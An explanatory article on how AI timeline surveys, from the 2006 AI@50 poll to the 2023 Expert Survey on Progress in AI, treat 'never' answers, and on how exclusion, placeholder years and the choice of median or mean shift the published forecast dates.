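# How "never" answers are handled when AI timeline surveys are averaged

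## How timeline surveys ask for dates, and where "never" appears

In an AI timeline survey, researchers, forecasters or members of the public estimate when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone. The milestone is usually a version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work, though the definition varies by survey. Such surveys go back to at least 1972. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a large recent one, the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which 2,778 researchers answered. Later writers tend to repeat a single year from such surveys, the year by which the respondents as a group give the milestone a 50% chance.

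Some respondents to AI timeline surveys think the event they are asked to date will never happen. They say so by ticking a box, typing a word such as "never" or entering an extreme number. An analyst can't average "never" with 2040 and 2075. How much these answers distort the average depends first on how the survey asked its question.

### The AI@50 poll

In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference held fifty years after the Dartmouth meeting on artificial intelligence. Veterans of that meeting, graduate students and a few theoreticians voted on multiple-choice questions with wireless handsets. The organizers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained the data and printed three of the questions in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. One, which drew 123 votes, concerned the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate "learning and every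 other aspect of human intelligence".

| Answer | Votes | Share of all 123 | Share of the 73 who did not say "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% | 8% |
| Between 11 and 25 years | 3 | 2% | 4% |
| Between 26 and 50 years | 14 | 11% | 19% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% | 68% |
| Never | 50 | 41% | – |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. Twenty-three people expected the milestone within 50 years, which is 19% of everyone who voted but 32% of those who did not say "never". The second figure describes only the people who thought the milestone would happen at some point, and readers who see it without that label will think the voters were much more confident than they were. The median vote falls in "more than 50 years" whether or not the fifty "never" votes count, partly because that category is so wide.

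The 41% is unreliable. *AI@50 Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, repeats two cautions from Luke Muehlhauser: many of the voters were probably college students, and some may have thought the question was partly about machine consciousness. The wording seems to have mattered, since on the same day only 15 of 110 voters said that we would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

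### Cumulative distributions and quantiles

Each AI@50 voter picked one box. A fuller answer attaches a probability to every date. Write F(t) for the probability, in one person's view, that the milestone has arrived by date t. F is that person's cumulative distribution, and it can only rise or stay level, because whatever has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Here is an imaginary researcher's:

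| Years from now (t) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 75 | any later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(t) | 10% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 70% | 70% |

A quantile converts a probability back into a date. The quantile for probability p is the earliest t at which F(t) is at least p. This researcher's 10% year is 10 years away, and the 50% year, also called the median, is 30 years away. There is no 90% year because F(t) never rises above 70%. The remaining 30% is the researcher's never probability, π, the chance that the milestone does not arrive at any date. In general, F(t) levels off at 1 − π.

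A respondent asked for the year by which a milestone is 90% likely may answer "never" and still think it more likely than not to happen, quite possibly within a working lifetime. The answer means only that their probability never reaches 90%, so analysts misread it if they treat it as a prediction that the milestone will never happen.

### Five ways to ask

Surveys use five main formats, and the same researcher leaves a different trace in each.

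| Format | The researcher's answer | Where the 30% never probability goes |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice by period | "Between 26 and 50 years" | It disappears |
| Single year | 30 years from now | It disappears |
| Fixed probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) | 10 years, 30 years, "never" | Into the third answer, as a word |
| Fixed years (10, 20, 50) | 10%, 35%, 65% | Into the 35% left over at 50 years, mixed with 5% for later dates |
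| Two-part, with a limit 75 years away | 70%; if it happens, 20 years | Into the 30% left over from the first part |

(The 20 years in the bottom row is the date by which half of the 70% has accumulated.)

Multiple-choice questions list "never" as an option, which makes those answers easy to count. But the answer doesn't show how probable the respondent thinks "never" is. Someone who is 51% sure that machines will never reach the milestone ticks the same option as someone who is certain of it.

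A single-year question has a related weakness. In a 1972 poll, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists for the number of years before "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". A respondent might give the most likely date, the 50% year or some sort of average, and the number doesn't show which. Respondents can answer "never" only by not giving a number, so people who think "never" has a 40% chance will mostly name a year.

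Fixed-probabilities questions, in which respondents give the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, produce "never" answers that carry more information. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, asked participants at a machine intelligence conference a question of this kind and told them to feel free to answer "never". Of the 35 who replied, two implied that human-level machine intelligence is impossible. Three more implied that its eventual probability is between 50% and 90%, presumably by giving years for the first two levels and writing "never" under the third, as the imaginary researcher would. In general, "never" at level p means that the never probability π is at least 1 − p, which is at least 10% for "never" under 90% and at least 50% for "never" under 50%. Even a person who writes "never" under all three levels allows a chance of up to 10% that the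 milestone arrives.

Not every timeline survey offers "never" as an answer. Müller and Bostrom added a "never" tick box to the menu of years in their survey, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had only an empty box with "years" beside it. Some people type "never" or "infinity" into an empty box, as happened in the 2023 survey. Others may enter an absurdly large number, and the analyst then has to guess whether they mean "never". In Sandberg and Bostrom's poll, the latest finite dates were the year 3050 for a 50% chance and the year 10,000 for a 90% chance. That form explicitly offered "never", so whoever wrote 10,000 perhaps meant it literally. On a form that doesn't offer "never", a million years and "infinity" may well express the same view.

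In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reexamined the 2023 answers on full automation of labor (FAOL), the milestone at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For the year by which respondents gave FAOL a 90% chance, the median answer was 100 years away and the mean was about a million years away. A few enormous entries could produce such a mean, whether respondents typed them or analysts substituted them for words such as "never".

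In fixed-years questions, the survey supplies the dates and respondents supply the probabilities. This format has no natural place for "never", and the closest answer is 0% at every date. Adamczewski's tables show that at least 15% of respondents gave FAOL a 0% chance even at 50 years. If their answers were consistent, they also gave 0% at 10 and 20 years. Zeros were rarer for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which in this survey means machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The respondent at the 15th percentile gave HLMI a 10% chance at 40 years. Answering 0% at every date is weaker evidence of a belief in "never" than ticking a "never" box, because it rules out only the next 50 years.

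The two formats also produce different dates. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to a format, and in 2023 the 50% year for HLMI was 17 years away among those given fixed probabilities and 34 years away among those given fixed years. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, and gave them equal weight.

In a two-part question, like the one used for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), people first give the probability that the milestone arrives before 2100, and then the year they expect if it does. "Never" is included in the remaining probability, along with arrival in 2100 or later.

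### Answers that only look like "never"

"Never" is most easily confused with "after the last date on offer". In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 replies listed in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never". BioEdge, a bioethics news site, combined the last two groups when it reported that 92% thought superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon", even though one of the comments it quoted was "Centuries most likely. But not never."

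People who are fairly concerned about AI can still choose the last dated option. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who was publicly worried about the risks, chose "more than 25 years". In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe pointed out that the 67.5% was consistent with an earlier survey, in which more than half of a group of highly cited researchers put even a 50% chance more than 25 years away.

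A respondent who answers "don't know" is not claiming that π is high. AI Impacts' questionnaire has no "don't know" option for its timing questions, and AI Impacts tells respondents to give their "current best guesses". Respondents with no idea of the date therefore either guess, which looks like any other answer, or leave the box empty.

Many respondents can leave a question blank. At AI@50, 123 people voted on simulating human intelligence but only 89 on another question the same day, so at least 34 of the first group did not answer the second. They may have been undecided or out of the room. The gap is larger in Michie's poll. Müller and Bostrom reproduce five figures from Michie's graph: 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. If each figure counts separate people, the total is 62%, leaving 38% unaccounted for. If those people all meant "never", 37%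 of the scientists expected adult-level machine intelligence within 50 years. If they instead left the question blank and an analyst drops them, the figure becomes 60%.

Respondents who mean "never" can still be answering slightly different questions. Sandberg and Bostrom told people to assume that no global catastrophe halts progress, and AI Impacts' HLMI question has a similar instruction. Its FAOL question has none, so a respondent who expects civilization to collapse first could reasonably answer "never" for FAOL and give a date for HLMI. AI Impacts also tells respondents to consider only whether machines could do the job, not whether anyone would use them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, nonetheless describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment. If researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, can read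 it that way, some respondents probably did too, and a person who expects societies to keep certain jobs for humans might answer "never" for that reason alone.

### From an answer to a published year

Coding is the first of four steps between the raw replies and the headline figure. Analysts turn each reply into usable numbers. When someone in the 2023 survey wrote 2033 instead of 10, Grace and colleagues subtracted the survey year. They read "<20" as 20, deleted words with no clear numerical meaning, and removed sets of answers that gave lower probabilities for later dates. Analysts also decide at this stage whether to keep "never" in the data and how to code it.

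To get a full distribution for each respondent, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a two-parameter curve for positive quantities, to that person's three points. The three points alone don't directly give probabilities for the dates in between or beyond. Half of the sample also gave years while the other half gave probabilities, and Adamczewski notes that analysts can combine the two halves only with full distributions. Simpler surveys skip this step and use the stated years.

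The third step is to combine the respondents' answers. An analyst can pick a date and take the mean or median of everyone's probabilities for it, or pick a probability, say 50%, and combine the years in which each person's forecast reaches it. Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities at each date, which gives one curve for the whole group.

The last step is to read a year off that curve. The 2023 group curve crosses 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL. Sarma and colleagues repeat both years and call them medians. They are medians of the averaged curve, but neither is the middle respondent's own 50% year. Other writers often omit one or both years. Adamczewski looked through twenty articles that cite the survey and found seven that gave a figure for either milestone. Six of those gave only the HLMI figure, and one gave both.

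## Leaving "never" answers out

The simplest way to handle "never" answers is to drop them and average the remaining dates. Müller and Bostrom did this in their 2012–13 survey, and other writers still quote the resulting dates.

### Three medians from three sets of people

Müller and Bostrom sent a short online questionnaire to 549 people in four groups and got 170 replies. These are the median years for each group:

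| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants of two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
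| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups once in each, so the 170 may include a few people twice.

The milestone was HLMI, defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is a lower bar than the 2023 survey's "every task". Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption. For each of the three probabilities, they either picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

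| Chance of HLMI | Ticked "never" | Dated answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 (1.2%) | 168 | 2022 | 2036 |
| 50% | 7 (4.1%) | 163 | 2040 | 2081 |
| 90% | 28 (16.5%) | 142 | 2075 | 2183 |

(The dated answers are what remains of the 170 if nobody left a blank.)

The paper mentions the exclusion in one line, above the "never" counts: "These answers did not enter in to the averages above." In their closing discussion, Müller and Bostrom wrote that experts expect AI to reach overall human ability "very likely (with 90% probability) by 2075", without noting that the figure leaves out "never" answers. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* repeats the medians but does not mention that anyone answered "never".

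Each row of the table describes a different set of people. Someone who answered 2050, 2200 and "never" pulls the first two medians later but isn't counted in the third. People who answer "never" at 90% probably also tend to give late 50% years, in which case the 90% median mostly excludes the people with the latest timelines.

In a small group, leaving out "never" answers can put the medians in an impossible order, even when each person's answers are consistent. Suppose one of five people gives a 50% year of 2030 and a 90% year of 2040, and another gives 2035 and 2050. The other three give 50% years of 2060, 2070 and 2080, and tick "never" for 90%. The median 50% year is 2060. With the "never" answers left out, the median 90% year is 2045, fifteen years earlier.

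The means have a different problem, which is that they include an answer of 5000 at full value but leave out an answer of "never". If one of the 28 people who ticked "never" had picked 5000 instead, the mean 90% year would have risen from 2183 to about 2203.

### The median of everyone

A median, unlike a mean, can include "never" answers without giving them a number. Finding the median only requires putting the answers in order, so an analyst can sort "never" after the latest date.

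Suppose n people answer and a share q of them say "never". That leaves (1 − q)n dated answers. The median of everyone is the date by which n/2 answers have accumulated, and all of those must come from the dated ones. As a share of the dated answers, n/2 is

(n/2) / ((1 − q)n) = 0.5 / (1 − q).

If a share q of respondents say "never", the median of all the answers is the 0.5/(1 − q) quantile of the dated answers. For example, if two of ten people say "never", the median is the 62.5th percentile of the other eight answers. When q is more than one half, the formula gives more than 100%, and there is no finite median because the middle answer is "never".

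| Answers | Share saying "never" | Median of everyone, as a percentile of the dated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 10% | 1.2% | 50.6th |
| Müller and Bostrom, 50% | 4.1% | 52.1th |
| Müller and Bostrom, 90% | 16.5% | 59.9th |
| AI@50, simulating human intelligence | 40.7% | 84.2th |

Converting these percentiles into years requires the individual answers. Müller and Bostrom said they would post the raw data on a companion site, but PT-AI's *ai polls* page now has only a reference to the paper, and its results page has the same summary tables as the paper. The paper also plots the answers as three curves but doesn't give their values.

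The published medians and means allow a rough estimate. Suppose the waiting times, counted from 2013, follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. The standard deviation σ of that bell curve satisfies σ² = 2 ln(mean/median), and any quantile of the waiting times is the median multiplied by exp(σz), where z is that quantile's position on a standard bell curve. For the 90% answers, the median wait is 62 years and the mean is 170, so σ is about 1.42. The 59.9th percentile has z = 0.25, so the wait there is about 1.43 times the median, or 88 years.

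That puts the median 90% year for all 170 at about 2101 instead of 2075. The same calculation moves the 50% median only from 2040 to about 2042 and leaves the 10% median at 2022.

The lognormal curve is an assumption, but it roughly reproduces the published standard deviations. It implies 434 years for the 90% answers, against a published 396, and 157 years for the 50% answers, against 153. Respondents tend to choose round years, so the true 90% median could easily be exactly 2100, or a decade or so to either side. Leaving out "never" answers had almost no effect on the 2040 figure that most people quote, but a large effect on the 2075 figure.

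### Very large numbers read as "never"

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete replies. The form had no "never" box. It asked when AI could feasibly match or exceed a typical human at 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that humans are currently paid to do. In the "narrow" scenarios, any number of specialized systems could share the work, while in the "broad" ones a single system had to be capable of it.

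Respondents typed the number of years until each scenario was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The researchers took anything over 5,000 years to mean "never" and discarded it. They borrowed this threshold from Müller and Bostrom's survey but made a mistake, because the menu in that survey ended at the year 5000, which was only about 3,000 years away.

Fifteen people answered "never" at least once. All 15 did so for both 99% scenarios, and fewer did for the easier ones. Each cell in the table gives the number of years from 2018 until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, with means and aggregates rounded.

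| Scenario | People read as "never" | Medians | Means | Aggregate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow | 5 | 5 / 10 / 28.5 | 9 / 22 / 75 | 3 / 12 / 28 |
| 90% of tasks, narrow | 6 | 10 / 25 / 50 | 34 / 65 / 184 | 10 / 25 / 49 |
| 90% of tasks, broad | 8 | 15 / 32.5 / 60 | 28 / 61 / 146 | 16 / 33 / 60 |
| 99% of tasks, narrow | 15 | 25 / 50 / 99 | 42 / 78 / 175 | 22 / 50 / 97 |
| 99% of tasks, broad | 15 | 30 / 50 / 100 | 58 / 106 / 219 | 28 / 56 / 99 |

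For the last column, Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each remaining person's answers and took the median probability at each date.

Two pairs of means are in the wrong order, although the medians are all in the right order. AI can't do 99% of tasks before it can do 90% of them, yet the mean wait for a 90% chance is 184 years for 90% of tasks (narrow) and 175 years for 99%. The exclusions may have caused this. Nine people were excluded from the 99% question but counted in the 90% one, and people who think AI will never do 99% of tasks probably gave very late dates for 90%. The 90% broad scenario also has an earlier mean than the 90% narrow one, 146 years against 184. It shouldn't, because a single system that can do the work would satisfy both. Only two more people were excluded from the broad scenario than from the narrow one, but two people who had each entered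 about 3,000 years for the narrow scenario would be enough to produce the gap.

Fifteen of 164 is 9.1%, so for the 99% scenarios the median of everyone is about the 55th percentile of the dated answers. The same lognormal estimate as before moves the 90% year for a broad system that can do 99% of tasks from 100 years away to about 117. This assumes that all 15 gave their extreme answer at the 90% level, where such answers are most likely. The paper doesn't break the 15 down by level, so the corrections at 10% and 50% could be much smaller.

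AI Impacts' summary table of timeline surveys lists 2046, 2074 and 2117 for this survey. Those years match the aggregate forecast for the hardest scenario, counted from 2018. The table also lists 164 participants, which includes the 15.

### Trends that run backwards

Leaving out "never" answers can make a survey's median date move later even when the only forecasts that changed have moved earlier. For example, five people might answer 2030, 2040, 2050, "never" and "never". With the "never" answers left out, the median is 2040. A few years later, the first three repeat their answers, but the other two now say 2090 and 2100. The median becomes 2050.

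Nobody had become more doubtful, and two people no longer believed that the milestone would never arrive, but a newspaper would report that experts had pushed their forecasts back by ten years. The mean of the dated answers would move even further, from 2040 to 2062. The median of all answers, including "never", is 2050 both times, because the two people who changed their answers were in the later half before and remain there.

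Leaving out "never" answers can also make the median fall when respondents become more doubtful. If the people who said 2090 and 2100 switch to "never", the published median falls from 2050 to 2040, as if respondents had come to expect AI sooner. So readers can learn little from a change in this median unless the surveyors also publish the share who said "never" each time.

Comparisons between surveys have the same weakness, and it gets worse if the analysts treated "never" answers differently. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked Müller and Bostrom's question to 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of a news site. The medians were 2035, 2061 and 2109 for the AI authors, and 2033, 2065 and 2118 for the robotics experts. The readers expected HLMI much sooner, with medians of 2026, 2039 and 2060.

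Walsh's respondents chose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". Walsh found medians by interpolating the cumulative distribution between the two nearest dates. But the medians of 2109 and 2118 are later than the last date offered, so he must have assigned an end date to "after 2100". He does not say in the paper what that date was or whether he counted "never" answers.

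Whether the analyst drops "never" answers and where the "after 2100" category ends could both change the median a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that 45% of a group choose 2100 or earlier, 30% choose "after 2100" and 25% choose "never". If the analyst keeps everyone, the median lies one-sixth of the way through "after 2100". That is 2108 if the category ends in 2150, and 2117 if it ends in 2200. If the analyst drops "never", 60% of the remaining people have chosen 2100 or earlier, and the median falls before 2100. So the safest reading of Walsh's two figures is "some time after 2100".

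Walsh had expected experts outside AGI research to be more cautious than Müller and Bostrom's respondents, many of whom came from AGI conferences, and his 90% median for AI authors is 34 years later than theirs. If he kept the "never" answers, though, his median should be compared with the estimate of about 2101, which removes most of that gap. The gap at 50%, between 2061 and 2040, would shrink by only about two years, so it probably comes from who answered or from four years of changing opinion.

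### Are "never" answers protests?

One reason to leave "never" out is that some people may tick it to reject the question rather than answer it. Müller and Bostrom coined the term HLMI partly to avoid this kind of resistance, because they thought phrases like "singularity" and "human-level intelligence" would put some experts off.

PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* includes objections from some respondents. One anonymous respondent said they had no interest in the questions and no opinion on them. Tom Ziemke complained that most of the questionnaire made sense only for people who believe HLMI is possible, and wanted an option for those who doubt it. J. Mark Bishop argued that someone might expect machines to master several separate professions without expecting any single machine to master most of them at once, and that the definition of HLMI "forces" such a person to answer "never".

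Bishop's comment is partly a complaint about wording, but it is also a reasoned forecast, because he went on to say that he could not seriously envisage a machine with the overall understanding that the definition requires. Another respondent, C.D. Spyropoulos, did not believe that digital machines could combine the many abilities that different professions need. An analyst who discards "never" answers as protests would also discard views like these. The comments do not come with the dates their writers forecast, so nobody can use them to count how many of the 28 were protesting.

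A person who rejects the whole question has no reason to give dates for 10% and 50% and then tick "never" only for 90%. Only two people ticked "never" at 10%, so at most two can have ticked it at all three levels. Even if an analyst removes both as protest answers, 26 of the remaining 168 people said "never" at 90%, and the median of all 168 answers is still the 59th percentile of the dated answers.

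Gruetzemacher and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. Of the 15 people who gave answers over 5,000 years, ten gave a smaller number for the easiest scenario, so most were distinguishing between the questions. Some also explained in the comment box that their extreme answers meant the scenario would never happen or was impossible.

The people who object most strongly to these surveys may not appear in the data at all. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire and called it biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to reply, and three did. They saw no reason in those three replies to think that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three is a very small sample, and comparing average dates can't show how many of the others would have said "never".

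Some respondents who thought HLMI was impossible may not have ticked "never". When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who meant that literally should have ticked "never" at every level, and at most two did. Perhaps some misread the option, which stood at the end of a long list. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between people's choices from this list and the dates they gave. Still, the mismatch suggests that a single tick box is an unreliable measure of who thinks HLMI is impossible.

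### Conditional forecasts

A better defense of exclusion is that readers may want a forecast of when the milestone will arrive if it arrives at all. Publishing such a conditional forecast is fine if it is labeled as one, but dropping the people who tick "never" doesn't quite produce it.

The imaginary researcher from the first section gives the milestone a 70% chance of ever happening. Assuming that it does happen, the researcher would give it a 90% chance of happening by the date when the original probability reaches 63%, which is nine-tenths of 70%. By straight-line interpolation, that date is about 47 years away. On Müller and Bostrom's form, the researcher would have answered "never" at the 90% level and been left out of the median. Their 2075 is therefore the median 90% year among people who gave one. It leaves out some respondents who think HLMI is likely, and the dates from those it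 includes still reflect their doubts that it will happen.

When a question asks for a single date, leaving out "never" answers gives a result closer to a conditional forecast. In 2023, the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI and animals, asked a representative sample of American adults when they expected various kinds of advanced AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports medians of two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. These medians leave out respondents who said it would never happen, so they describe only the people who expect each kind of AI.

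The paper's most prominent forecast, given in the abstract, is a median of five years until sentient AI arrives. In the same project, 23.8% of people said AI could never be sentient. If the five-year median leaves out a group that large, the median for all respondents would be the 66th percentile of the remaining answers.

Some questionnaires don't offer "never" as an answer, so it is excluded before the analysis begins. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about when AI will have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system. Their fixed-probabilities question had no "never" option, and they warn that this may have made the dates earlier and less reliable.

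Answers to a separate question in the same survey show how much the form may have affected the results. Dreksler and colleagues asked everyone for the probability that AI will never have subjective experience, and the median answer was 10% among the researchers and 25% among the public. At least half of the public sample therefore gave "never" a chance of 25% or more, so their consistent answer to the 90% question would have been "never". Respondents who received that question had to name a year anyway, and the public's median was 2075, 25 years earlier than the researchers'.

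## Counting "never" as an infinite or very distant date

An analyst can keep "never" answers by counting each one as infinity or as a very large number of years. The choice between these hardly affects the median but greatly affects the mean.

### Medians, means and placeholder dates

Sorting "never" after the latest date already treats it as infinity. This works for other percentiles as well as the median. If a share q of respondents say "never", percentiles below 1 − q are dates and those above it are "never". At the 90% level of Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey, 16.5% ticked "never", so the 75th percentile is a date but the 85th is "never".

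A single infinite answer makes the arithmetic mean infinite, however many people gave dates. To get a finite mean, the analyst has to replace "never" with a placeholder date, M years away. If the dated answers have a mean of m, the mean of all the answers is

(1 − q)m + qM.

If an analyst replaces "never" with a very large number of years, M, the mean is roughly qM, where q is the share of people who answered "never". In a hypothetical survey of 875 people, the median answer is 50 years, four people answer "never", and the other 871 answers have a mean of 100 years.

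| Placeholder for "never" | Mean of all answers (years) | Median of all answers (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 104 | 50 |
| 10,000 years | 145 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 years | 4,671 | 50 |
| 100,000,000 years | 457,242 | 50 |
| Infinity | Infinite | 50 |

A geometric mean, which multiplies the answers instead of adding them, is less sensitive to the placeholder. In this example, changing it from 10,000 years to 100,000,000 raises the geometric mean by about 4%. But if 16.5% of people say "never", the same change makes the geometric mean 4.6 times as large. Adamczewski considered using the geometric mean to average years without letting the largest values dominate, but found that it had numerical and conceptual problems. The median was the only method of combining years that he could apply.

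### The rule in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

In their January 2024 preprint on the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Grace and colleagues report that they changed answers such as "never" and "infinity" to 100,000,000 years. They add that their analysis "was insensitive to the value of this upper bound."

The exact placeholder date would matter in a plain average of the years, but it plausibly makes little difference to the published results. The headline years come from averaging all respondents' probabilities at each date, and a respondent who expects the milestone in a million or a hundred million years adds almost nothing to the probability for 2100. The placeholder can matter more when a respondent gives ordinary dates for 10% and 50% but answers "never" for 90%, because it then affects the curve fitted to all three answers.

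The placeholder dates don't affect their significance tests either. To check whether the 50% years had really changed since 2022, Grace and colleagues compared trimmed means, which leave out a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers. No placeholder enters the calculation as long as the share trimmed from the top is larger than the share of people who said "never". The trimmed mean fell by 12.5 years for HLMI and 37.5 years for FAOL.

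The journal version, published in October 2025, keeps the rule for 2023 but gives a different one for 2022. In that survey, Grace and colleagues set "never" to "the maximum year given by other respondents". But a later passage in the same appendix, on how they cleaned the data from both surveys, mentions only the 100,000,000-year rule. The first statement is more specific, so it is probably the right one for 2022. AI Impacts' page on the 2022 survey lists some of the edits to the data but gives no rule for "never". For the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes how the curves were fitted and averaged, but its sections on elicitation and statistics give no rule for "never".

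Under the 2022 rule, "never" counts as the latest date any respondent gives, so a single answer can move it from 500 years to ten million. Medians are unaffected, because "never" still ranks last, though now tied with the latest date. But raw means from the two surveys aren't comparable, since the change in placeholder alone could make FAOL appear hundreds of thousands of years further away.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says the surveys can accurately track changes in opinion because their wording is almost identical each year. Comparisons could still be inaccurate if analysts code the answers differently, but the published ones use averaged curves and trimmed means, which should be largely unaffected.

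### How many people wrote "never" in 2023?

Grace and colleagues report how many answers they excluded from the 2023 data and why, but not how many "never" answers they recoded. Readers can roughly estimate that number from the raw means in Adamczewski's tables, because each placeholder raises the mean by 100,000,000 divided by the number of respondents.

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 774 people answered the FAOL question, about half of them in the fixed-probabilities format. For HLMI, 875 of 1,712 people had that format, and applying the same proportion to FAOL gives an estimated 396 people. Each placeholder would therefore add about 253,000 years to the FAOL mean and about 114,000 years to the HLMI mean.

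| Milestone and level | Median (years) | Mean (years) | Mean divided by the effect of one placeholder | Likely number of placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAOL, 10% | 40 | 508,000 | 2.01 | 2 of 396 (0.5%) |
| FAOL, 50% | 70 | 784,000 | 3.10 | 3 of 396 (0.8%) |
| FAOL, 90% | 100 | 1,010,000 | 4.00 | 4 of 396 (1.0%) |
| HLMI, 10% | 5 | 41 | 0.00 | 0 of 875 |
| HLMI, 50% | 20 | 1,310 | 0.01 | 0 of 875 |
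| HLMI, 90% | 50 | 457,000 | 4.00 | 4 of 875 (0.5%) |

The extra 0.10 in the 3.10 for FAOL amounts to about ten million years, so somebody probably typed a number of about that size for the 50% level. That person must also be one of the four at the 90% level, because a fifth person with an answer of at least ten million years would make the mean about 1,035,000 or more. They may have written "never" for 90% or typed 100,000,000, which would look the same in the cleaned data.

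These counts are inferences from rounded averages. Adamczewski posted the data and his code in a public repository, *espai*, under the username tadamcz, so readers can check the counts against the individual answers.

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 16.5% of respondents ticked "never" for a 90% chance of HLMI, compared with about 0.5% in the 2023 survey. The surveys differed in too many ways for this gap to show that AI researchers had almost stopped believing in "never". More than ten years of AI progress separated them. Müller and Bostrom polled four small groups, while the 2023 survey went to everyone with a findable email address who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The milestones also differed, but Müller and Bostrom's HLMI was easier to reach, so it should have attracted fewer "never" answers.

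The format may well matter most, because people in the 2023 survey had no "never" box to tick. Some may have typed a large number instead, since at least 15% of the FAOL group put the 90% year 500 or more years away. Others may have left the third box blank, which would have led Grace and colleagues to exclude the whole answer. They excluded 568 of 17,793 answers as incomplete, across all the milestones and both formats. Many of those respondents were probably skipping a question, but even a few dozen hidden "never" answers would outnumber those that can be inferred from the means.

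The 2023 survey also suggests that question format matters. At least 15% of respondents in the fixed-years half gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years, while only about 1% of the fixed-probabilities half seem to have written "never", even for the 90% level. The figures needn't match, since 0% within 50 years is a weaker claim than "never", but the small number of "never" answers is poor evidence that few respondents had serious doubts.

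### Censored dates and the Kaplan–Meier curve

If a five-year medical trial ends while many patients are still alive, their survival times are right-censored, meaning the researchers know only that these patients survived more than five years. In a timeline survey, "more than 50 years" is right-censored in the same way, because the respondent has a later date in mind but the form doesn't record it. "Never" is not censored, because the respondent has answered the question completely by saying that the event won't happen.

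The standard tool for censored data is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier introduced in 1958. At each date tᵢ when an event occurs, let nᵢ be the number of people still under observation who have not yet had the event, and dᵢ the number who have it on that date. The estimated share of people who have not had the event by time t is

S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every tᵢ up to t.

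Censored people count towards nᵢ until the researchers lose track of them. In a timeline survey, the "event" can be the arrival of a respondent's own 50% year. The curve then shows the share of respondents whose 50% year has come, not the probability that the milestone has arrived.

Suppose ten people are asked for their 50% years. Five say 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 years from now. Two choose "more than 25 years", the last dated option on their form. The other three say "never".

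| Years from now | People still counted just before | S(t) | Share whose 50% year has come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 20 | 9 | 80% | 20% |
| 30 | 6 | 67% | 33% |
| 40 | 5 | 53% | 47% |
| 60 | 4 | 40% | 60% |

The last column levels off at 60%, and the median is 60 years. Only three people said "never", but the curve leaves 40% of the group without a date. Half of the six people whose answers are known to be later than 25 years said "never", so the method in effect counts one of the two censored people as a "never" too.

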